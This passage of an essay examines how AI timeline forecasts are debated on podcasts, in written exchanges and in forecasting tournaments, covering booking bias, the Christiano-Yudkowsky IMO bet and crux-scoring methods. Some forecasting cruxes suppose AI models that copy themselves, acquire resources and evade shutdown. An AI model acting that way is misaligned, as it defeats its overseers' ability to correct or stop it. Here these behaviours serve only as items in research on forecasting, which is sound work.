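This may not apply directly to people who predict superintelligence by 2027. Tetlock's experts forecast politics and economics, where predicting no change works well. With AI, "no change" could mean another year without AGI, or another year in which the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling, and the two assumptions lead to very different dates. In Todd's comparison of recent forecasts, the superforecasters, who were chosen for the kind of record Tetlock admires, underestimated AI progress more than the AI experts did.

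Hedgehogs are also sometimes right when it matters most, so a host who invites only foxes can miss important correct predictions as well as bad ones. Tetlock told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs had made a disproportionate share of the most far-sighted predictions of the previous 50 years, even though their predictions were worse on average. He gave the example of Winston Churchill, who recognised the danger of Nazi Germany in 1933 but was badly wrong about self-government for India.

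Tetlock was describing a world of sound bites, but in a long recording a hedgehog has time to add qualifications, and some do. Kokotajlo, for example, said "maybe 2028, maybe 2029" in his first answer in November. The summary omits that qualification, which is in the transcript, so Tetlock's warning may apply more to the titles, summaries and clips of a long interview than to the interview itself.

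### How booking can distort the apparent range of opinion

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, of whom 20 have short timelines, 60 have middling ones and 20 have long ones. Suppose also that hosts find the people at both ends livelier, and are three times as likely to book any one of them as any one researcher in the middle. For every 60 middling guests, there will be 60 with short timelines (20 × 3) and 60 with long ones. The two ends will supply 120 of those 180 guests, or 67%, although they make up 40% of the field.

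| Timeline | Share of the invented field | Share of guests if both ends are three times as likely to be booked | Share of guests if only the short end is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20% | 33% | 43% |
| Middling | 60% | 33% | 43% |
| Long | 20% | 33% | 14% |

If hosts favour guests who expect AGI very early and guests who expect it very late equally, listeners would still get the average forecast about right, but they would greatly overestimate how divided researchers are. If hosts favour only guests who expect it very early, listeners would also think the field expects AGI sooner than it does. A joint debate can leave out the forecasts in between completely, because the format requires two people who disagree.

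No systematic count of AI podcast guests by timeline has been found, so the real booking rates are unknown and the threefold preference is only an assumption. Someone could make such a count from transcripts, but not from episode titles, since "30 Years Away" implies a date ten years later than the one Erdil gives. They would also need a rule for the many guests who never give a date and, for comparison, a survey of the whole field that asked about the same event.

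Even the labels given to guests depend on who else is on the show. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett represented "short timelines" in Epoch AI's conversation, with a median of about 2035 to 2040. In November 2026, Erdil was the sceptic, with a median of 2040. The two medians are for somewhat different events, but a listener who remembered only the labels would think the two men were far apart.

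### Investments, sponsors and owners

Patel disclosed his investment in Mechanize in the written introduction to the episode with its founders, Erdil and Besiroglu. Listeners can infer from this that he has a reason to make them look good, but not how to adjust the date. If anything, a company that wants to automate all work should be worth more if that is possible sooner, and Patel spent much of the interview arguing that 2045 was too late.

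AI companies also advertise on the show. Scale, which sells training data to the big laboratories, and Google's Gemini sponsored that same episode. The September round table's sponsors included Grok Bot, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In the advertisement, Patel says his team uses it to suggest edits to interviews and to pick out candidate clips, which he then reviews. There is no evidence that a sponsor has influenced a question or a clip. These companies don't obviously gain more from a forecast of 2027 than from one of 2045, since both imply that AI will transform the economy. If sponsorship has any effect, it is more likely to disadvantage guests who think AI is overrated, though Patel has invited several sceptics of current methods, including Sutton.

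In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a live technology programme that John Coogan and Jordi Hays present for three hours every weekday. OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would keep choosing its own guests and making its own editorial decisions. But the show reports to Chris Lehane in the company's strategy department, and the executive who announced the purchase also wanted the show's team to help with OpenAI's communications and marketing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026).

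Martin Peers of The Information, whom KQ2 quotes, thought the promise irrelevant because he couldn't imagine TBPN doing a hard-hitting piece on OpenAI under any owner. If he is right, the purchase changed little about the show's tone. It still changes how a listener should treat the show's judgements about timelines. In October 2025, after the Sutton and Karpathy interviews, Roytburg quoted Coogan as an observer of a technology community suffering from "whiplash". If Coogan comments on the next pessimistic interview, he will do so as an employee of a company whose value depends on how soon people expect AGI.

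Shapira openly uses his debates to promote a cause. He closed the Narayanan episode with an appeal to join a march for an AI treaty, followed by a donation drive. In the introduction, he tells readers that his guest's forecast falls outside the "sane zone" and invites them to see whom they agree with. Guests have some influence over this framing. Shapira (2026) hosted a $10,000 debate between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and an anonymous AI director, and left the name Doom Debates off it because Yudkowsky considers the word "doom" harmful.

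### Do disclosure, balance and open opinions help?

Disclosure is useful, but it covers only known interests, such as a host's investment in a guest's company. A host can't list everyone who was never invited, or whose employer kept them from saying something useful.

Inviting opposed guests in successive episodes deals with part of that. Patel presented Erdil and Besiroglu as offering "a totally different scenario" from the one Kokotajlo and Alexander had described two weeks earlier, and anyone who heard both episodes got two well-developed cases. But a host who chooses guests this way can end up with the two ends of the debate and nobody from the middle. All four guests also expected AI to transform the economy. The two episodes gave only a few seconds to the position that full automation will take centuries, which Erdil said is what you get by extrapolating the share of the economy that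 AI has automated so far. He attributed this kind of extrapolation to the economist Robin Hanson and said that he and Besiroglu disagreed with it.

A host with a known opinion can be better than one who hides it. Patel has published his views several times. In June 2025 he explained why he didn't think AGI was right around the corner, and in a December essay he described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term" and "explosively bullish in the long term". Listeners can use these views to guess which answers he will accept too easily.

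A host can also sharpen a question by stating an opinion. Patel told Amodei that "diffusion is cope", meaning that people blame slow adoption when the real problem is that AI can't yet do the work. He argued that taking on an AI is much easier than hiring a person. Amodei had to explain in detail what holds up a sale, and a neutral question about adoption might not have drawn that out. For a few minutes, the interview was as much about Patel's theory as about Amodei's forecast. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, wrote that he had basically never disagreed more with an opinion of Patel's. He thought Patel then partly retreated to a different claim, that AI isn't AGI yet.

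By November 2026, Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, so he was no longer the natural person to challenge Kokotajlo on dates. Erdil could do that instead, and a host who largely agrees with one expert has good reason to bring in a second. Kokotajlo could correct the introduction because he was there when Patel gave it, but a guest who objects to a published title or summary has to do so elsewhere, where many people who saw the original will miss the objection.

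## Do written exchanges get further than spoken ones?

People who publish a written argument don't depend on a host to summarise it fairly. They have time to check facts, they can show the chart or code behind a claim, and readers who know more can correct them in the comments. But an awkward question is easier to ignore on a screen than across a table, and going by the experiments on voices, writers probably come across as less intelligent than they would in speech. They may also lose many readers. Under one of the best-known written exchanges about AI, a reader recommended a shorter comment thread to anyone who, like him, had found the whole series "long and difficult to read".

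### Christiano and Yudkowsky look for a bet

That series came from a debate in September 2021, when Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for several days in a chat channel. Cotra and a few others joined in, and Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky (2021) published part of the transcript that November. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed less about when AGI would arrive than about how suddenly it would. Yudkowsky had argued with the economist Robin Hanson about the same question years before, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor in arguing for a gradual takeoff.

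Christiano thought that someone would build an AI that could improve itself explosively in a month before anyone built one that could do it in a day, and that the slower explosion would happen first. Yudkowsky thought a strange prototype could end the world even if no earlier version had earned much money.

Writing helped most with facts about the past. Yudkowsky saw AlphaZero as evidence that AI can leap ahead of a trend, and Christiano thought he was exaggerating the leap. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky record that in the session of 21 September, Christiano worked out from published charts that the system had reached its strength at Go about five or six years ahead of the trend. He measured strength in "stones", a unit based on the head start that a weaker player receives. Yudkowsky distrusted this unit and thought Elo, the rating system used in chess, was the obvious choice.

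Christiano replied that his stones already stood for a fixed number of Elo points, but he redid the calculation. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of ordinary progress in about five, so AlphaZero was 11 years early. He subtracted a few years for extra hardware and for a bias in the ratings, then wrote in an edit that his best guess was 10 years, "which I agree is just a lot bigger than 5".

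This took about two and a half hours and doubled his estimate. On a podcast, the first figure would probably have gone unrevised. But the higher estimate didn't change Christiano's opinion of how AGI will arrive, because he thought such jumps become much rarer as a technology grows into an industry and more people compete to improve it.

The two men did not answer every question, even in writing. In an earlier session, Christiano predicted that Nvidia would do worse than other companies exposed to AI, because it could not keep selling its chips at ten times their cost. Yudkowsky had no competing forecast, but asked how long Nvidia's profit margin would take to shrink. Christiano's next message returned to an earlier subject, at which point a host could have repeated the question.

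Writing to each other did not keep Yudkowsky and Christiano calm either. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not written his opening critique as calmly as such arguments should be written. Christiano told him he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky had failed to understand him, wasn't trying to, or was "just saying kind of annoying stuff as a rhetorical flourish".

Christiano wanted to settle the disagreement by betting, and in the comments on that session he offered to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology. But both expected the next few years to look fairly ordinary. Yudkowsky described his own story as business as usual until the world suddenly starts to end, and Christiano's as smooth growth until that growth ends the world. Someone who holds either view would predict next year by extending the same trend, which made it hard to find a bet.

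Cotra suggested a way round this in a later session of her conversations with Christiano and Yudkowsky. They could choose a basket of tests and bet on how many would see scores rise over two or three years by more than the growth in model size implied. Yudkowsky doubted that they would agree on what counted as a break in a trend. He imagined that he would point to a trend, Christiano would cheerfully bet that it would continue, and he would protest that the trend was his. He thought Christiano's theory, taken by itself, implied fewer surprises than the data showed. But both of them could look at the data before forecasting.

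Bets about the distant future were no easier. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's view made it much more likely that the world economy would double within four years before the end of the world. In the comments on his *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put a 25% chance on four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. He admitted that this bet was unsatisfying for Yudkowsky, who would collect only when the world had less than four years left.

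### The bet they found

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a checkable disagreement, over whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for secondary-school students. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano first said it was significantly more than five years away. After looking up old problems and medal thresholds, he settled on 8% for a gold and 4% for solving the hardest problem (*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*).

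Commenters improved the bet, or at least exposed its weaknesses. One, who had won a silver medal at the IMO and served on the jury of a harder competition, argued that a gold was far more likely than a solution to the hardest problem. In a year when the questions suited it, like 2015, a specialised program might solve the five easiest and score 35 points out of 42 without coming close to solving the sixth. Christiano called this "quite plausible". A podcast would be very unlikely to include someone with this commenter's background.

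The bet's wording still caused trouble, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano meant an AI built before that year's contest in July. Christiano posted detailed rules for conceding on the page of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money market on Manifold. The AI had to exist before 15 July, finish each day's problems in four and a half hours, and submit one proof per problem, with no partial credit. He said he would have given 10% instead of 8% if the AI had been allowed until December to attempt the 2025 problems. One trader still feared that somebody would admit to being wrong by the letter of the bet but claim to have been right in spirit.

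Shortly before the contest, traders put the chance at 45%. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes how Google and OpenAI then each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold. Both models failed on the sixth problem, which was the hardest. The market resolved to "yes", which Christiano confirmed, so Yudkowsky had won. The commenter had also been right about the pattern, though general language models produced it rather than a specialised program.

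### How much did the result settle?

Christiano had calculated beforehand how far the result should shift an observer's trust. Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. Since the gold was won, an observer who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Without a gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to 1 (0.92 ÷ 0.84). One commenter thought even 2 to 1 was far too strong and proposed 1.05 to 1, because neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely accepted this.

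Christiano had said in advance that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He added that they would rise less if the AI won without being able to solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. But he warned that the bet had little bearing on the main dispute, which was whether progress is smooth in fields where many people are already investing heavily, because few people had invested in proving theorems by machine. He thought plenty of other questions did bear on that dispute, but the two of them hadn't found one on which they disagreed.

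The contest also revealed little about AI. Epoch AI found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones models could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. A model somewhat better or worse than these two might have got the same result. The main achievement was reliability, since each model had one attempt at each problem and made no logical errors in the five proofs.

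Christiano and Yudkowsky debated in writing for several days and then waited nearly four years for one result, which moved a neutral reader from 50% to at most 67%. By then, one commenter had lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

The written record did prevent one kind of argument. Christiano had complained that Yudkowsky kept claiming past surprises as victories for his view without having predicted them. Nobody can do that with the Olympiad, because both men wrote down their probabilities, and how much the result would count as evidence, three years beforehand.

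### The same camps in speech and in print

Kokotajlo and his critics have argued in both formats, which allows a closer comparison. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, came out in the same month as *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. (Arvind Narayanan, of Princeton University, is not the Prakash Narayanan whom Shapira interviewed.) Kokotajlo had already met Narayanan on a podcast, Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), whose hosts hoped to find common ground. The two men met again in June 2025 for a debate of just over an hour, Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025).

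The debate shows how speech lets people challenge each other's assumptions immediately. Thirteen minutes in, Kokotajlo asked whether superintelligence would arrive within ten years. Narayanan disputed the whole idea. He said most tasks are more like writing than chess, because writers are limited by their knowledge of the world and their readers' patience for being persuaded, and more computing power doesn't help much with either. Kokotajlo replied that superintelligence only had to be slightly better than the best people at everything that mattered. Narayanan asked why a slight advantage would speed up the economy so dramatically.

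They went on like this for another 20 minutes, until one of the hosts said he still couldn't tell where they disagreed. Kokotajlo then suggested that Narayanan did not expect superintelligence soon and, separately, did not think it would transform the economy quickly if it came. Narayanan agreed. It had taken 23 minutes to get an answer, but in print Narayanan could have disputed the definition and never answered.

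In a spoken debate, an opponent can also correct a mistake immediately. When Narayanan said that a million fast copies were supposed to make things go a million times faster, Kokotajlo replied that his estimates never came close to a million, and Narayanan apologised for misremembering.

Five months later, both camps signed a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen signed for *AI 2027*, and Narayanan and Kapoor for the other side. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, including learning, adapting and working together, but faster and more cheaply. They agreed on eleven points:

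- Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology.
- Strong AGI that companies built and deployed within the next decade would not be one.
- AI will probably match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years.
- It may still fail at everyday errands in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then.
- AI will be at least as important as the internet.
- Nobody has solved alignment.
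- Today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems.
- Developers should be open about their safety measures and let independent auditors check them.
- Governments need enough technical expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

Some of this had come up in the debate, where both men said that 2027 would look much like 2025 and that developers should design systems assuming that any one AI might be untrustworthy. But neither mentioned benchmarks or said how long AI might go on failing at errands. On both subjects, the essay also shows where the two men disagree.

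| Question | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| What would it show if AI beat experts on every current benchmark? | Some benchmarks, especially those that test AI research, are important evidence that AI is close to automating that research | Very little about whether AI can do the job; people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| What would produce strong AGI? | Rapid progress once AI automates AI research | A long feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace |
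| When will AI handle simple errands reliably? | Plausibly within 5 years, probably within 10 | Probably much later |
| Could other controls make up for unsolved alignment? | For weaker AI, but probably not for strong AGI | They will help to manage the effects of AI |

The first row is the most useful for anyone following the argument. Both sides have already predicted the next record score, so it would favour neither Kokotajlo nor the other side. They all thought AI might beat the best people by 2027 or 2028 even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games.

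The errands are a better test, though a slow one. None of the five would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Erdil, who has much longer timelines than Kokotajlo, had told Patel that AI would probably be able to book a flight by the end of 2025. The two forecasts don't quite conflict, because booking a flight once is easier than doing it reliably.

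A joint text can hide disagreement because everyone who signs it has to accept the wording. Someone who sees a 10% chance of an event and someone who sees a 90% chance can both agree that it is "possible". The essay's only dates for strong AGI are one camp's medians: 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. Narayanan and Kapoor gave none. A reader asked in a comment what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The authors had written that they were still working on measurements that could tell the two futures apart.

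The agreement also came partly from talking. Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who wrote the first draft, had spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for short-term predictions on which the camps strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they failed, much as Christiano and Yudkowsky had in their chat. Carlini based his draft on conversations with the others, who then rewrote it until they were satisfied that it stated their views. In putting those views in writing, they had to decide exactly how far they agreed.

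In June 2026 Kokotajlo appeared on stage again, this time with Kapoor, at a live recording of Hard Fork in San Francisco. Hard Fork (2026) advertised a conversation about their "differing visions", with Kapoor expecting AI to spread like a normal technology and Kokotajlo expecting an unprecedented acceleration very soon. None of the eleven agreements appears in the notice. The episode also included Patel, a dancing robot and audience questions, so the two men can't have had long to explain what a benchmark does and doesn't measure.

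### A fault in the equations

During the June 2025 debate, Kokotajlo repeated his estimate of a 25-fold speed-up in AI research. He called the calculation hasty, referred listeners to an appendix on the website, and summarised one of the methods. Narayanan replied with general points about bottlenecks and did not address the arithmetic. Patel had not gone through the model's equations in April either.

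Later in June, a pseudonymous forum writer called titotal did go through them. He read the description and code of the separate model the team used to predict when AI would match the best human programmers, and published a long critique. One of his main targets was a growth curve.

Part of the model extends METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. On an exponential curve, each doubling of that length takes the same time. *AI 2027* also gave a lot of weight to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the second takes 4.5 and the third about 4. Infinitely many doublings would take only 50 months in total (5 ÷ 0.1), so the curve reaches tasks of infinite length in just over four years, whatever task length it starts from.

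This makes the forecast oddly insensitive to how good AI is now. If AI can complete one-hour tasks today and the goal is tasks of about 1,000 hours, it needs ten more doublings. If it can manage only one-minute tasks, it needs about six doublings on top of that.

| AI's starting point | Months to reach the goal on the exponential curve | Months on the faster curve |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour tasks | 50 | 33 |
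| One-minute tasks | 80 | 41 |

The weaker AI arrives two and a half years later on the exponential curve but only eight months later on the faster one, even though it starts out about 60 times worse. titotal concluded that the early date depended heavily on the choice of curve, which had not been justified well enough.

Lifland, answering for the team, defended faster-than-exponential growth by arguing that an AI able to do everything people can do would have no limit on the length of its tasks, so the curve has to shoot upwards eventually. This is a reasonable argument that the doublings will speed up at some point, but it doesn't show that they have started to, or that 10% is the right amount. He accepted some of titotal's other criticisms, and the team revised the model.

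The dates also moved. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the time of the joint essay, their medians were two to four years later, which a footnote in Asterisk attributes both to events and to improvements in the model. Nobody outside the team can tell how much of the shift came from the critique.

Patel could have exposed the problem without any algebra by asking Kokotajlo how much later his date would be if today's AI were 60 times worse. The answer, "eight months", would have sounded wrong to almost anyone. But it is an odd question, and someone who had already run the code would be the most likely to think of it.

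## Do formal forecasts and structured collaborations resolve the disagreement?

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent days looking for a short-term prediction they disagreed on, and Kapoor, Larsen and Carlini spent two days at a workshop doing the same. In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to continue the search for eight weeks, with moderators, a reading list and a formula for scoring whatever they found. A larger, less structured project that the Institute ran the year before had hardly changed either side's views.

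### The tournament of 2022

The earlier attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. The Institute took 169 forecasters (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) through four stages of forecasting and discussion about threats to humanity.

An ordinary forecasting tournament rewards accuracy, which works when the answers arrive within a year or two. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that rewarding accuracy works poorly for questions about human extinction, because forecasters learn too slowly whether they were right and good early indicators are hard to find. The Institute also rewarded people for writing explanations that made other participants' forecasts more accurate, so everyone had a reason to share their best arguments.

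The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion. They thought this would be puzzling if people weighed evidence like ideal statisticians, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will prove them wrong. In support, they noted that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

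That pattern fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Someone who sincerely expected business as usual until the world suddenly began to end, as Yudkowsky did, would have made the same forecasts.

Critics had simpler explanations. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about extinction, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was not enough. Peter McCluskey, who took part, admitted that he had been "unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped in 2022". He had spent so long on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people disagreed.

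### Eight weeks on one question

The Institute designed its April and May 2023 adversarial collaboration partly to test these complaints. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

It covered AI risk over the rest of the century, so timelines were only one part of the argument. Participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that left the world, for at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

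The eleven sceptics came from the tournament, where each had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained the forecast well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected each of them to put that chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them. Because the Institute picked people who disagreed strongly and seemed likely to cooperate, the results can't show how a typical expert would respond to the same treatment.

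The sceptics began by reading essays on AI risk, and most of them also attended three one-hour sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Most of the argument then took place in writing, on a forum the Institute had built. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

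| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the two sides' medians narrowed by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned side became less worried. Six of its eleven members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they could have learned without taking part in the collaboration. The sceptics' forecasts barely changed, and their mean fell while their median rose.

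Alexander's explanation probably doesn't account for most of the remaining gap. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written about its own views. For example, the concerned participants knew that sceptics think it would be very hard to kill literally everyone, and the sceptics knew that the concerned side sees alignment as a hard technical problem.

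A reader commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the project pointed out that the sceptics' version of the concerned side's list left out its top argument, that humanity's survival would need many things to go right. The sceptics' own leading argument was that extinction would need many things to go wrong. People who treat survival as the normal outcome will ask the other side to justify each step towards extinction, and vice versa. Patel and Alexander had the same dispute in 2025, when Patel proposed starting from a 0.01% chance and Alexander denied that any starting point was neutral.

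### How much is a crux worth?

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. The Institute turned 33 of them into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each. Participants spent about an hour on each of four questions. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. From these answers and the original forecast, the Institute calculated how likely each participant must think a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

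Suppose Alice sees a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown, and she would raise her forecast to 28% if it did. To be consistent, she has to drop to 15.7% if it doesn't (0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 ≈ 20). The value of the crux to Alice is the size of each move, weighted by how likely she is to make it:

value = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not-C) × D(P(U | not-C), P(U))

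Here C is the crux, U is the catastrophe, and D measures the distance from an old probability q to a new one p:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The logarithms give more weight to changes in small probabilities than plain percentage points would, because moving from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the estimated risk. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's crux is worth 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to her, so the crux provides about 2% of the value of certainty. The concerned group's best cruxes scored about the same.

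A second measure is how far apart two people should expect to be once they know the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues applied it to a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. The pair's crux was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
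|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Averaging Blake's and Yael's odds gives the event a 22.2% chance. The expected gap is then about 21.7 points (0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2), one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale instead, which makes the reduction slightly larger, at 5.35%.

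The gap shrinks only because Blake thinks the event is less likely than Yael does. A consistent forecaster expects her own forecast to stay the same on average, so Yael expects hers to stay at 22.9%. If Blake gave the event a 31.5% chance, as Yael does, the expected gap in percentage points wouldn't change. The two sides therefore have to assign different probabilities to a short-term crux. Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet because a bet requires the same kind of difference.

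### The best cruxes they found

The question about METR was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, while the runner-up was best for only seven.

Even so, most of the convergence expected from it would come from concerned participants becoming slightly less worried, not from the two sides meeting in the middle. The median sceptic saw a 1% chance that evaluators would find these abilities by 2030, and the median concerned participant saw a 25% chance, so both thought it more likely that evaluators would find nothing of the kind. In that case, the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk would fall from 25% to about 23%. If evaluators did find these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

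Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would come to see at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI. For the concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, would halve their estimates of the risk. If at least three did, the median concerned forecast would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not move. Learning the answer to this question would be expected to widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%.

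The answers to some questions often debated in public had no informational value for the median person on either side. These questions included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030, whether the government would require companies to test AI before deployment, and whether AI would write academic articles and popular apps by itself.

The 5% figure refers to only one question. Several surprising events together could move people much further, but the Forecasting Research Institute didn't ask for forecasts that combined them. The sceptics' low starting forecasts also limited how much they could expect to change their minds, because someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of going above 1% later. Most of the forecasts took ten minutes, the sample was small, and a reader on LessWrong found several of the Institute's definitions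 confusing. The Institute accepted that better cruxes might exist and invited readers to propose them.

### What carries over to timelines?

The two camps agreed on the question closest to a timeline. Asked how likely AI was to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, the median sceptic said 90% and the median concerned participant said 88%.

The two groups disagreed about what would happen next. The Institute asked in what year, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering "never". The sceptics explained the delay by saying that the last few per cent of tasks might include many important ones, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might decide not to use such an AI or find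 it too expensive. Erdil similarly argued to Patel that jobs are more complicated than they look, but he was defending a date of 2045 for remote work.

Part of the disagreement about risk was about timing. The Institute broadened its question from extinction to include the deaths of half the population and severe drops in well-being, and extended the period to 1,000 years. The median estimates were then much closer, at 40% for the concerned side and 30% for the sceptics.

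| When one of the bad outcomes first happens | Concerned median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

The concerned side expected any disaster to come this century, whereas the sceptics spread the risk over the whole millennium. But timing can't explain the whole disagreement. The median forecasts that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 were 12% for the concerned side and 0.02% for the sceptics, a far larger ratio than in the first row of the table.

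The participants also forecast whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned side's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But even within each camp, participants disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, because it would require very powerful AI. Eight thought it would make one less likely, because people would evidently be keeping that AI under control. The other four thought it would make no difference. Two guests who debate explosive growth for an hour may therefore learn little about how dangerous the other thinks AI is.

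The 5% result shouldn't be applied to timelines. Events before 2030 are weak evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, because 70 more years will remain. People whose median dates for AGI are 2030 and 2045 should learn much more from the same few years, and their answers to the right short-term questions should differ more sharply. This argument is theoretical, however, and nobody has yet run a collaboration of this size on timelines. At their 2025 workshop, Kapoor, Larsen and Carlini failed to find the sharp disagreements over short-term predictions that the argument implies.

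### Where current forecasts stand

The Institute's median of 2050 for AGI comes from a standing panel of experts, which it now surveys periodically, along with a group of superforecasters. The superforecasters' median in the 2026 survey was slightly earlier, at 2047. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters were far less worried about extinction than the AI experts. The two studies did not have all the same participants, but the figures suggest that forecasters can expect AGI early and still consider the danger low.

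Metaculus forecasters predict earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the companion question about a "general" system (about 1,900). Since early 2025, the first date has moved about ten months later and the second about three months later.

The later Metaculus date is still 15 years earlier than the one from the Institute's superforecasters and 18 years earlier than the one from its experts, but the gap is hard to interpret because the definitions differ. To count on Metaculus, a system must, among other things, be able to control a robot that assembles a detailed scale model of a Ferrari, a condition that Rosenberg and colleagues borrowed for one of their cruxes. The Institute's definition excludes occupations that are mainly physical, so it is easier to meet in that respect. But it requires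 AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every other occupation, which may well be harder than assembling the model.

### How much does the wording matter?

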